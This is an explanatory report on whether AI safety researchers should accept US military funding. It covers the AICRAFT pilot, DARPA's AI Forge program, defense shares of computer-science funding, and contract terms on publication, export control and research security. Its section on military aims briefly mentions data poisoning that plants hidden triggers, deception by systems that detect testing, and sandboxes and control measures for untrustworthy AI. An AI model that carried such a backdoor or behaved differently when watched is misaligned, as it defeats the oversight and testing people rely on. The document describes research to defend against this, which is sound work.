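# Accepting Military Research Funding for AI Safety and Robustness Work

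## Why AI safety researchers are offered defense money

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, alignment, is the effort to make systems pursue what people intend. US defense and intelligence agencies fund closely related work because they want AI that keeps working under attack and does what its operators tell it to do. Some safety researchers welcome that money, while others think their field should refuse it.

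In early 2026, a small project called AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent) offered alignment researchers defense-funded engineering help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, paid for the project. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and markets AI systems to government, ran it. AE Studio would pick six researchers and lend each one an engineering team for a two-week pilot to test a single risky idea in alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or AI control (keeping a system within bounds even if its aims are bad). Each researcher would spend about four hours in total and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers would put in more than 60 hours. Each pilot would end in a written report, and AE Studio would recommend the most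 promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension. Applications closed on March 27.

AE Studio argued that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers, who are far more numerous, could do the testing. It also argued that no military can field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently once conditions change, so military requirements would create well-funded demand for alignment. The company hoped that successful pilots would then help justify government spending on a scale that philanthropy cannot match.

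One reader, writing as an opponent of war, argued in a comment under the announcement that militaries are the worst actors when it comes to misuse. They want AI that is dangerous by design, the reader wrote, so aligning a system to a military only makes a better weapon. The reader compared the offer to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with greener extraction, and said that anyone serious about safety would have to give AI firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful conduct.

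Mike Vaiana, replying for the project, pointed out that DARPA was funding AICRAFT as basic research, category 6.1 in the defense budget, and that the agency pays for more applied work under other categories. He wrote that even someone who shared the reader's values need not conclude that the work should stop, unless they wanted all basic alignment research to stop. This is a fair answer to anyone who took the pilots for weapons development, but a weaker one to the objection actually made, because the announcement had presented military deployment as the reason the sponsor would want results.

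Another respondent argued that the Defense Department will build AI whether or not alignment researchers take part, and will build it worse without them. The respondent dismissed the call for peaceful values as a wish with no technical proposal behind it. The strength of the first argument depends on who would replace a researcher who refuses, which varies considerably between projects.

Other readers asked who would judge the proposals (AE Studio would), who would own the code, and what could hinder publication. AE Studio had promised applicants a decision in April. It does not appear to have since published results from the six pilots or announced an extension for any of them. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded, reports that it still actively engages with DARPA.

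### The agencies and how a program runs

DARPA is the sponsor that AI researchers are most likely to encounter. The agency told the Congressional Research Service that it looks for transformative change rather than incremental advances (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2020). Its budget is $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the intelligence agencies, but it is outside the Defense Department, under the Director of National Intelligence. The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own research offices, such as the Office of Naval Research.

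These sponsors can be closely involved. The Air Force pays for the MIT AI Accelerator, which has launched more than 20 projects since 2019 with over 150 faculty, researchers and students. Every project team includes Air Force personnel, who act as go-betweens with the Defense Department.

A DARPA program usually begins with one program manager. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* explains that these managers conceive, plan and oversee its research, and that every program has an end date. A manager with an untested idea may first pay for a "seedling", a small project, such as AICRAFT, meant to show whether the idea deserves more funding. Kent State University's faculty guide, *Doing Business With DARPA*, explains that if a seedling does well and becomes a full program, DARPA publishes a call for proposals known as a broad agency announcement.

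Teams can also approach the agency without waiting for a specific program. In one open call, DARPA (2025) took executive summaries, longer abstracts and full proposals on a rolling basis for a year. To save everyone effort, program managers read the summary and tell the team whether they are interested before anyone writes a full proposal. The agency then reviews the proposals, selects some and negotiates terms. The program manager follows the progress of the funded teams, called performers, and decides whether their funding continues.

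### Grants, contracts and subcontracts

The legal form of an award determines how much say the sponsor has, though researchers often call any outside money a grant. With a grant, an agency supports a piece of research but largely stays out of the work. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that agency staff expect to take a substantial part in the work. With a procurement contract, the government is buying something, and the seller must deliver what the contract specifies. According to DARPA's *Contracts Management* page, these contracts come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets the government's general purchasing rules, and a defense supplement to that regulation. An "other transaction" is a more flexible agreement that is exempt from most of those rules.

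In its guidance for proposers, DARPA says it supports research mainly through cooperative agreements, so academics used to civilian grants are unlikely to get the same from DARPA. In an earlier version, it mentioned grants only for its Young Faculty Awards.

Under a subcontract, researchers receive Defense Department money through another organization. The agency makes its award to a lead organization, called the prime, which hires others to do part of the work and passes on whichever of the agency's conditions apply to them. In AICRAFT, for example, researchers with a university or company post could take part only if they were able to enter a subcontractor agreement with AE Studio. A subcontracted researcher may never sign anything with the Defense Department, and has to ask the prime what conditions come with the money.

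### The larger offer: AI Forge

DARPA has since offered much more. On June 1, 2026, it opened a program called AI Forge to universities, jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. The program covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter by program manager Matthew Marge (2026), describes projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. People soon shared the letter with the alignment community, calling the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems.

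This is the closest thing so far to the government investment that AE Studio hoped to prompt, though AICRAFT is very unlikely to have caused it. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for a DARPA-led program on the same three subjects, and DARPA held the planning workshop in January 2026, before the AICRAFT pilots could have begun.

AI Forge runs through subcontracts too. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, sends out the call and collects five-page abstracts. A governing council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who sign with Riverside Research for twelve months and demonstrate their results to the council at the end. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that operates the program's website, gives the conditions of the first round:

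- a budget of at most $1.5 million, including overhead
- a lead researcher who is a US citizen or permanent resident and gives the project at least a fifth of their time
- separate paperwork for every foreign participant, permanent residents included, and approval before the pitch stage
- results released under a permissive open-source license

The last condition will reassure people who associate military money with secrecy. By late August 2026 the first round had closed and the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. DARPA does not appear to have named any winners since then.

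### Why the military wants robust AI

DARPA gives its reasons in *AI Forge* (2026), its report for applicants. Military systems operate where lives are at stake, sometimes faster than people can supervise, and against opponents trying to make them fail. An opponent might slip manipulated files into training data, and very few can be enough to plant a hidden flaw that appears only in particular circumstances. It might also use its own AI to probe a system thousands of times a second. DARPA argues that industry neglects such problems because solving them brings no quick profit. But eight leading AI companies helped choose the problems, so industry can't be neglecting them entirely.

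Much of the report could have come from an alignment research agenda. DARPA asks for ways to prevent goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralization, where a system behaves well in training but fails badly in new situations. Alignment researchers have long worried about both. DARPA also wants models that detect the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for guidance when stakes are high. It asks for sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a system can do, designed on the assumption that the system may be untrustworthy. It also wants tests, including tests for deception, that still work on systems that can detect they are being tested.

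Some joint work with the military is hard to object to, whatever one's views. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes how Stanford engineers and the Air Force's Test Pilot School tested an AI "copilot" that helps pilots diagnose faults in an emergency.

DARPA's aims differ from those of safety researchers on whom a system should obey and how much caution is justified. DARPA defines AI control as making systems that "reliably execute human intent", and in these settings the human is a military or intelligence operator. It wants containment that does not make missions less effective. On continual learning, where a system keeps updating itself from live data, DARPA starts from the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to fix the security problems. A safety researcher might study those problems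 and conclude that nobody should deploy such a system yet, but the call for proposals leaves little room for that conclusion. The civilian partner, the NSF, also expects benefits beyond safety. One of its officials said that the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

So a researcher's view of the overlap will depend largely on which danger worries them most. A better way of detecting deception is worth having, whoever funds it, to someone who mainly fears AI escaping all human control, but a researcher more worried about what governments will do with obedient machines may think it makes matters worse. Much of the quarrel over AICRAFT was about this difference in fears, and calling the work basic research does not settle it.

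AE Studio's prediction that military needs will drive alignment forward also looks shakier than the company suggested. The Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, put speed first in its AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define the phrase, which may refer to agreement between offices as much as to the aims of AI systems. His orders are clearer. He counted testing and certification policies among the "blockers" to remove where they inhibit rapid fielding, set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and asked for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. DARPA may sincerely want systems that are safe to rely on, but its parent department has told the people who buy and field AI that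 they will be measured on how fast they deploy it.

### Who is deciding

People arguing about whether "we" should take defense money usually mix up three decisions. A researcher decides whether to accept an award, a university decides whether to permit it, and the researchers in a field might decide together to refuse such funding.

AICRAFT left the decision to take part almost entirely to individuals. For an academic with four hours to spare, the university mattered mainly because of its rules on outside consulting. AI Forge approaches the university first. DARPA asked each institution for a single expression of interest, authorized by a senior administrator, so the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* notice told faculty that they could not reply on their own. In the funding round, each university could submit only one abstract, with a signed letter of endorsement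 from its administration. Researchers therefore cannot lead a project if their university stays out, and the university may join even if they don't want to take part.

The considerations also differ between individuals, universities and research fields. An individual has to think about conscience, career and whether someone else would do the work anyway. A university's rule also binds people who disagree with it. Forbidding the money limits what some staff can study, while welcoming it means accepting terms that bar some of their colleagues from leading projects because of their citizenship. For a field, the number of people who refuse matters most. One refusal may change nothing, but refusal by most of the qualified people would change what the military can build, for better or worse.

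The people arguing over AICRAFT moved between these decisions without saying so. The objector asked whether a forum for safety researchers should carry such offers at all. Vaiana defended one project. The later reply was that military AI would be worse if every alignment researcher refused. Even if that prediction is correct, a single applicant can learn very little from it about their own two-week pilot. A researcher can turn down the money and also oppose a ban at their university, or take an award this year and be willing to sign a joint refusal once enough colleagues have signed.

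## How much academic computer science depends on defense money

Some fields would lose far more funding than others if they refused defense money. The Defense Department is the largest outside funder of academic computer science in the US. In fiscal year 2024, it supplied 44% of the federal money that universities spent on computer science research and 29% of the money from all sources.

Those percentages come from a yearly survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the NSF. The survey goes to every US university and college that grants bachelor's degrees and spends at least $150,000 a year on research (NCSES, 2025). There were 925 of them in 2024, and 95% replied. Each institution reports its research spending by field and source of funds.

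### Calculating the share

By the simplest calculation, the Defense Department supplied 44% of the federal money that universities spent on "computer and information sciences" in 2024 ($1.151 billion of $2.597 billion). The NSF came next with $910 million, or 35%. These figures come from one row of NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

Academic computer science relies on defense money almost three times as much as academic research in general. Across all fields, the Defense Department's share of federal money was only 16%, largely because the government spends so much on medical and biological research.

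Universities also spend money that doesn't come from the federal government. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* puts computer science spending from all sources at $3.956 billion. The Defense Department's share of that total falls to 29% and the NSF's to 23%.

Universities' own funds made up another 22%, but a department couldn't use all of it to replace defense money, because NCSES's figure includes overhead costs that outside sponsors didn't reimburse and contributions that universities commit to sponsored projects. The Defense Department provided 37% of the funding that didn't come from universities themselves.

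The 29% figure is the best starting point for a university estimating how much of its field's budget would disappear without defense money. For a researcher who relies on outside grants, 37% is a closer estimate. The 44% figure only compares parts of the federal government with each other.

### The trend since 2006

The Defense Department was not always the largest funder. The table below compares its share of federal money for academic computer science with the NSF's. The 2006 figures come from *Federally financed academic R&D expenditures, by source of funds and S&E field*, and the 2016 figures from the National Science Board's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by federal agency and field* (2018). The next three rows come from successive editions of NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by federal agency and R&D field*.

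| Fiscal year | Defense ($ million) | All federal ($ million) | Defense share | NSF share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 295 | 1,015 | 29% | 42% |
| 2016 | 604 | 1,443 | 42% | 41% |
| 2020 | 942 | 2,001 | 47% | 37% |
| 2022 | 1,008 | 2,185 | 46% | 35% |
| 2023 | 1,089 | 2,418 | 45% | 35% |
| 2024 | 1,151 | 2,597 | 44% | 35% |

In 2006 the NSF funded almost 50% more academic computer science research than the Defense Department did. By 2016 the two were about level, and in 2024 the Defense Department funded a quarter more than the NSF. The 2006 row is only roughly comparable with the rest, because a new survey replaced the old one in 2010 and NCSES revised its list of fields in 2016, but the change is too big for definitions alone to explain.

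The Defense Department's share of federal funding recently dipped from 47% to 44% because spending by other agencies grew faster. Its own spending on academic computer science still grew by 22% between 2020 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, as did the NSF's. Spending by the Department of Health and Human Services rose by 70%, from a much lower base. Defense funding's share of money from all sources rose from 21% in 2006 to 30% in 2023, then fell to 29% in 2024.

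These figures predate the upheaval in federal research funding under the second Trump administration. *University Investments in Research Continue to Grow, According to New Data* (Andrews) notes that a university's 2024 fiscal year typically ended in June 2024. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the NSF had awarded far fewer grants than usual with nine days left in its 2026 fiscal year. Such a shortfall would raise the Defense Department's share, but slowly, because universities spend most grants over several years. NCSES released the 2025 survey in the fall of 2026, so anyone deciding now should recalculate the share from the newer tables.

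### What can distort the figure

The 44% includes big defense laboratories, which is probably the main reason it is misleading for an ordinary computer science department. Many of these laboratories are university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), which have long-term relationships with a defense sponsor. NCSES counts their spending as the university's. Johns Hopkins spent $4.129 billion on research in 2024, more than any other US university. Its Applied Physics Laboratory spent $2.550 billion of that, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

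It isn't clear how much of the computer science money goes to such laboratories, but there are signs that it is a lot. SSTI, a nonprofit that tracks technology-based economic development, found that universities in Maryland, where the Applied Physics Laboratory is, spent $415 million on computer science in 2023, compared with $337 million in California. It wouldn't take much to erase the Defense Department's lead over the NSF. If $241 million of the Defense Department's 2024 money went to these laboratories, and they received no other federal money for computer science, the two agencies would be level as funders of everyone else, at 39% each.

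Growth at such a laboratory can also hide a decline in research spending across the rest of a university. Penn State (2026) announced that its research spending had grown by $32.2 million in a year. Spending at its Applied Research Laboratory, which the Defense Department largely funds, grew by $48.2 million, so spending in the rest of the university must have fallen by about $16 million.

The figures exclude federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, nonprofits and companies run for the government under long-term contracts. NCSES surveys these centers separately and reports that they spent $7.1 billion of Defense Department money across all fields in 2025. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory is one of them, so it doesn't raise the academic share as Johns Hopkins's laboratory does, although both work largely for the military. But when an FFRDC pays for research on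 a campus, the university is supposed to record the money as coming from the center's government sponsor.

Money from IARPA is harder to trace. NCSES names six federal agencies in its tables and groups the rest under "other", where money from an intelligence agency belongs. But IARPA often has other agencies, including Army offices, handle its contracts. Universities are supposed to report the original source of funds "when possible" in the survey questionnaire, *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, but a university that looks only at who signed the award may well report the Defense Department instead. The error can't be enormous, because "other" agencies provided $197 million for computer science in 2024, and even if all of it came from intelligence agencies, which is very unlikely, the combined defense and intelligence share would be 52%.

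A bigger problem for AI researchers is that NCSES has no category for machine learning or AI safety, so the Defense Department's share of federal funding for machine learning could be higher or lower than the 44% for computer and information sciences. That category also covers subjects such as databases and networks, while plenty of machine learning research takes place in electrical engineering and statistics departments. The Defense Department paid for 60% of federally funded research in electrical, electronic and communications engineering, but only 28% in mathematics and statistics. Adding electrical engineering to computer science raises the share from 44% to 53%, but it also brings in much hardware work unrelated to AI.

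Double counting is another source of error. If one university passes $2 million to another as a subcontract, both report it. Universities reported $6.0 billion in subcontracts from other universities in 2024, about 5% of all their research spending. This would inflate the Defense Department's share only if its projects involve more subcontracting between universities than other agencies' projects do. That seems plausible for large team programs, but the totals don't show whether it is true.

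### Spending and obligations

Another measure of federal research funding is obligations. NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* defines these as the value of orders placed, contracts awarded and similar commitments in a given period, regardless of when the money is due. An agency may record a whole award in the first year, while the university might spend it over four.

Obligations therefore vary much more from year to year than spending does. According to NCSES's *Federal Funds for Research and Development* (2026), federal obligations for computer science research rose by 30% in 2024, to $6.7 billion, then fell by 24% in the preliminary figures for 2025. Almost all the swing was in basic research. University spending on computer science rose by 9% in 2024. The obligations also cover companies and the government's own laboratories, so a ratio of figures from the two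 surveys would be misleading.

The Defense Department's share of all federal research and development funding is a poor guide to how much universities depend on it. In 2024 the department accounted for 50% of federal research and development obligations, or $97.9 billion, but universities spent only $10.2 billion of its money. Most of the department's research and development budget pays for prototypes and for developing military systems. Basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of that budget in 2022, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of military funding for academic AI.

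### One university against the average

A national average is a poor guide to any particular university. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon, one of the leading universities for AI, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. That figure covers research in every field, so it is not comparable to the 44% national figure for computer science. The nearest national equivalent is the Defense Department's share of all university research spending, which was 9% in 2024. By that comparison, Carnegie Mellon is between four and five times as dependent as the average.

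Carnegie Mellon's share is high partly because it has no medical school, so it gets little of the health money that dominates the budgets of most large research universities. It is also strong in computing and engineering, which the Defense Department favors everywhere, and it runs the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center that the Defense Department sponsors. Widder and colleagues do not say whether the 42% includes the institute. If it does, the figure for ordinary academic departments could be much lower.

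The University of Texas at Austin is another heavy user of defense money. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) puts its Defense Department spending for fiscal 2025 at $393 million out of $1.37 billion, or 29%. The university also leads the country in NSF-funded research, with $182 million. The defense money supports, among other things, a UARC that builds sonar for submarines and a center for making advanced chips, so a machine-learning professor there can learn very little about their own department from the 29%. The university's research office could tell them more if it is willing to break down awards by department and leave out the special laboratories.

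### Counting funders in acknowledgments

The survey can't isolate research on robustness or alignment, but published papers offer another way in. Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, often with an award number. Someone who wants to know how far a subject relies on defense money can count them:

1. Choose the papers by a fixed rule, such as every paper on adversarial robustness at one conference in one year with an author at a US university.
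2. Copy out the funders that each paper names, and match each office to its parent department or agency.
3. Decide what makes a paper defense-funded. The usual choice would be any mention of a defense sponsor, but one could also give a paper with three funders a third of a point for each.
4. Divide by the number of papers, and report separately how many named no funder.

The last step can make a large difference. Suppose that, of 200 papers, 120 name a funder and 48 of those name a defense agency. The defense share is then 24% of all the papers but 40% of those that name a funder. Many of the 48 will probably also name the NSF, so the shares of different funders will add up to more than 100%.

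Nobody seems to keep a regular count of defense-funded machine learning papers, as NCSES does for spending. A researcher may have to make one, which takes a few days for a narrow subject. A handful of famous papers can show that defense money has paid for influential safety research, but not how common that is.

Widder and colleagues studied a different set of documents, 7,187 files from the Defense Department's calls for proposals between 2007 and 2023. The calls are good evidence of what research the department wanted to fund, but, as the researchers acknowledge, finding out what it did fund would require looking at the contracts.

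Funding acknowledgments are also an imperfect measure. They rarely give amounts, so a travel grant can count as much as a program worth millions. Some authors list every award their group holds, including ones that had little to do with the paper, and others forget to list any. The count also misses research that a sponsor keeps from publication. Company researchers may have no outside funder to thank because their employer pays for everything, so a subject with many industry papers will look less dependent on defense money than its academic research is.

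Neither the survey nor a count of acknowledgments can show what would happen if the money stopped. Two laboratories might each get 30% of their budget from the Defense Department, but one might spend it on an extra project it could drop without much harm, and the other on computers that everyone shares. These methods also can't show whether a professor preferred a defense sponsor or turned to one after the NSF rejected their proposal. For a particular laboratory, it's better to check the accounts for salaries and equipment that have no other source of money.

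## Checking the budget category and the terms of an award

Before accepting defense money, a researcher can check the award's budget category and terms. The budget category shows roughly how close the sponsor expects the work to come to a military system, and the terms determine who can take part and who can read the results. The university's sponsored research office usually negotiates and signs for the researcher, so anyone with objections should raise them with that office before the proposal is submitted.

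### The budget category

The Defense Department divides its research and development budget into numbered activities, and researchers call the first three 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. *Budget Activity Codes*, from the nonprofit MITRE, reproduces the official definitions from the department's Financial Management Regulation.

- Basic research (6.1) is study of the fundamental aspects of phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". In AI, this could mean working out why a tiny change to a photograph can fool a neural network.
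- Applied research (6.2) is study of how "to meet a recognized and specific need", short of developing a particular system. A team might design a classifier for aerial photographs that still recognizes vehicles under misleading paint, and test it in the laboratory.
- Advanced technology development (6.3) puts components together into prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests. The same classifier would reach this stage when engineers installed it in a prototype drone and flew it in an exercise.

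The definition of basic research ties it to "long-term national security needs". This is a much looser link than the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required, though critics argue that such research is still directed toward war. AICRAFT's claim to be 6.1 work therefore describes the purpose of the money but does not limit later use. The regulation lists better surveillance, tracking and guidance among the possible results of basic research.

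If an offer doesn't mention the category, the researcher can ask the program manager for the program element number, which identifies a line in the defense budget. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the Army's basic research on AI as 0601601A, its applied research as 0602180A and its advanced development as 0603040A. The third and fourth digits usually give the category, but some lines beginning with 0603 belong to the later prototype stage, 6.4, so the activity column is worth checking too. The type of call doesn't show the category, because the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, in force since February 2026, lets officials use a broad agency announcement for anything from 6.1 to 6.4.

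The same budget document gives the latest amounts:

| Category | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | $2.35 billion | $2.14 billion | −9% |
| 6.2, applied research | $7.16 billion | $6.09 billion | −15% |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | $12.09 billion | $16.94 billion | +40% |

These are the ordinary annual amounts. A separate budget law added one-time money for 2026, including $5.4 billion for 6.3 but only $50 million for 6.1. If Congress agreed to the request, basic research would be 20% below its 2025 level, and researchers looking for defense money would probably find more of it for prototypes. Congress may not agree, and it had not yet passed the 2027 defense appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reported in mid-2026.

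The cuts are also uneven. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) shows the Army's basic research falling by $129 million, about a quarter, while the defense-wide account, which includes DARPA, gains $13.7 million. For 2027 the Army requested nothing under any of the three AI lines mentioned above, which together received $68 million in 2026. The Army may have moved the work to other lines, but a team funded through one of these three should ask how its second year will be funded.

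### Whether the work counts as fundamental research

For publication, the budget category matters less than whether the government accepts that the work is fundamental research. The term comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to keep some of it secret, it should classify that research rather than attach informal limits to unclassified work.

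"Fundamental" therefore doesn't mean the same as "basic". In memoranda of 2008 and 2010, the Defense Department applied the directive to its own awards. It treats 6.1 research as fundamental wherever it takes place, and 6.2 research as fundamental if it takes place on a university campus. It makes a rare exception for applied work that is very likely to reveal how military systems perform, or manufacturing methods unique to defense. A nonprofit doing 6.2 research in its own offices gets no presumption that the work is fundamental, which matters in AI safety because many of the field's researchers work outside universities.

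A project may no longer count as fundamental research if the university's contract gives the sponsor a veto over publication, limits who may take part, or brings controlled data into the work. Even a professor's private promise to hold back some results can put that status at risk.

Publication restrictions can also come up late in the process. In June 2026, the Department of War's *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026) invited historically Black and tribal colleges to apply for 6.1 grants from the Army. The department expects applicants to propose fundamental research and does not anticipate restricting its publication, but it may still select a proposal that doesn't qualify as fundamental. In that case, either officials help rewrite the work plan until it qualifies, or the applicant accepts restrictions to get the award. A researcher who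 has just been selected for $2 million is in a poor position to argue, so it is better to settle the matter while drafting the proposal.

### Approval before publication

In a procurement contract, the clause to look for is DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016). DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the general purchasing rules. Under this clause, a contractor may not release unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. There are three exceptions:

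- The contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, after the sponsor and the researchers have agreed its scope.

A 6.1 label isn't on the list. Neither is a program manager's assurance that publishing will be fine, however sincere.

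Requests for approval are due at least 10 business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the reply, and silence doesn't count as permission. This fits badly with how machine learning researchers publish. Submitting a paper to a conference sends it to outside reviewers, so the authors need approval before they submit. Conferences then often give authors about a week to answer reviewers' criticisms. A team that runs a new experiment in that week would need approval again, and the notice period is longer than the week. The clause covers every medium, so code, talks and a student's thesis need approval too.

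Only the contracting officer can lift the restriction, and the university's research office has to make the request. The best result is a written determination that the campus work is fundamental research. Failing that, the university might offer the sponsor a fixed period to comment on drafts, without a right to block them. If nobody notices the clause, a student may finish a thesis that they can't submit, or the university may breach its contract by posting a preprint. Safety researchers also risk being unable to publish the results they most want to publish, because a sponsor may be least willing to release a finding that a system is unsafe.

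Searching a contract for the clause's wording is safer than searching for its number, because the department has been rewriting DFARS. The law firm Wiley explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) that the department is putting the changes into effect before making formal rules. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* page lists a February 2026 revision of part 204, which sets out when officials should use this clause.

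### Controlled unclassified information

The government uses the term "controlled unclassified information" for information that is not secret but still has rules on who may see it and how to store it. The relevant category in defense contracts is "covered defense information", which the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) defines. It includes controlled technical information with a military or space application. Examples of technical information include data sets and source code.

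The definition covers information that the contractor collects or develops while carrying out the contract, as well as marked files from the sponsor, so a team's own test results could qualify. The team would then have to keep them on computers that meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, and report any cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification scheme, which was due that November. Contractors can rely on self-assessment for now, but the standard still applies.

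The security clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, goes into every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products, so a researcher can infer little about a project from seeing it in an offer. It matters more whether the work will actually involve covered information, because fundamental research by definition can't involve any. A single controlled data set could cause an otherwise open project to lose its status as fundamental research.

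The university can ask the contracting officer to list in the contract exactly what is covered, or to leave the controlled data with another team. If it does neither, a student may copy the data to a shared cluster where much of the department can read it. The university would then have failed to protect the data, and might have trouble finding out who had seen it.

### Export control and foreign staff

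Export rules can apply inside a single laboratory. Showing controlled technical data or code to a foreign colleague can count as an export and may require a license. Fundamental research is largely exempt, which is another reason to protect a project's status as fundamental research.

A defense sponsor can't waive export control rules, because the State and Commerce departments administer them. A university has to obey them even if its contract doesn't mention them, but it can ask the sponsor to keep controlled items out of the project. Otherwise, a professor might recruit a doctoral student from abroad and discover a year later that the student can't see the data her thesis depends on.

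Some awards also limit foreign participation directly, as AI Forge does. The university can try to negotiate such a limit before signing, though in a competitive program it may have to accept the limit or decline the award. It should consult its export control office before agreeing, because excluding foreigners from work that would otherwise be open can weaken the case that the work is fundamental research.

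### Rights in data and code

Under a grant, the university can usually keep the copyright in what its researchers write, while the government gets a license to use it for federal purposes, which include military ones. Under a procurement contract, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the work. If the government paid for all the development, it generally gets unlimited rights to use the code, alter it and pass it to others. If private money paid for part of the development, the government's rights are usually narrower. Under either kind of award, a researcher can't use a software license to stop the military from using code it paid for.

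The university's research or technology-transfer office negotiates these rights with the contracting officer, and much depends on what the office submits with the proposal. Contractors normally must list any earlier code whose use they want to restrict. A group that forgets to list a library it built with other money may give away more rights than it intended. The detailed rules changed in February 2026 under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, so older university guides may cite the wrong clauses.

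If the contract contains the disclosure clause, the team needs the same approval for an open-source release as for a paper, even if it owns the code.

### Terms passed down through a subcontract

A contractor bound by the disclosure clause must put a similar requirement in every subcontract. Subcontractors send their requests to the prime contractor, which forwards them to the contracting officer. The prime contractor therefore sees every draft before the government does, and can delay a request by being slow to forward it.

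*Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, from the defense manufacturer Textron Systems, closely follows the official clause but gives an "Agreement Officer" the power of approval. That job title usually indicates an "other transaction", so even these more flexible agreements can contain the clause.

The prime contractor can drop conditions it added itself, such as a right to remove its trade secrets from a paper, but it can't waive the government's. A university should therefore ask for the relevant government clauses and any written determination covering its part of the work. The contractor may paste its standard terms into a subcontract for campus research that the contracting officer has already accepted as fundamental. If nobody at the university checks, the university will accept restrictions that the government didn't require.

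### Research-security review

Officials check lead researchers for foreign ties even when the research is open. They do this after provisionally choosing a fundamental research proposal, using a decision matrix that the Department of War (2026) has updated. They look at foreign recruitment programs, funding, patents and links to organizations on thirteen government lists.

A project cannot receive an award if a lead researcher currently takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", such as one that pays researchers to transfer intellectual property without permission or to hide an affiliation. It also cannot receive one if it would involve active collaboration with a listed organization, although an assistant secretary can waive this ban for listed universities.

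Other findings from the past five years require "mitigation", meaning steps to reduce the risk, and officials decide these steps case by case. Such findings include money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and having a coauthor at a listed organization. Under the matrix, coauthorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal, and international collaboration that involves none of the listed factors needs no mitigation.

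AI researchers may run into these rules more easily than they expect. The department has put Alibaba on one of the thirteen lists, which names Chinese military companies. Alibaba went to court, and in July 2026 a judge temporarily lifted a contracting ban connected with lobbyists, which was one consequence of the listing. The department told its contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes, so a paper written with an Alibaba researcher could trigger mitigation. The matrix also bars funding for research "using equipment from" a listed organization, but doesn't define equipment. Applying this to a downloaded model would strain the wording, but a team planning experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models should get an answer in writing.

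The university negotiates any mitigation and can challenge a rejection. Under the Army's 2026 grant terms, a university that learns of a prohibited tie during the project must report it within five business days, and the government may end the award. Leaving out even a harmless tie is risky, because reviewers treat a pattern of omissions as a concern.

The department has since made problems harder to miss. In January 2026 it announced a shared repository of risk reviews, more annual spot checks, and plans for automated vetting and continuous monitoring, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. DARPA may now know about concerns the Navy had about a researcher.

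In August 2026 the Department of War went further and ordered 30 academic institutions, which it did not name, to audit their ties with foreign organizations of concern. They had to check whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, draw up plans to reduce the risk, and end "problematic partnerships". The deadline was August 31, and their eligibility for future federal research funding, not only defense money, was at stake. A professor at one of these universities who has never taken defense money could still lose a collaborator in China because of the audit.

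### One project under two awards

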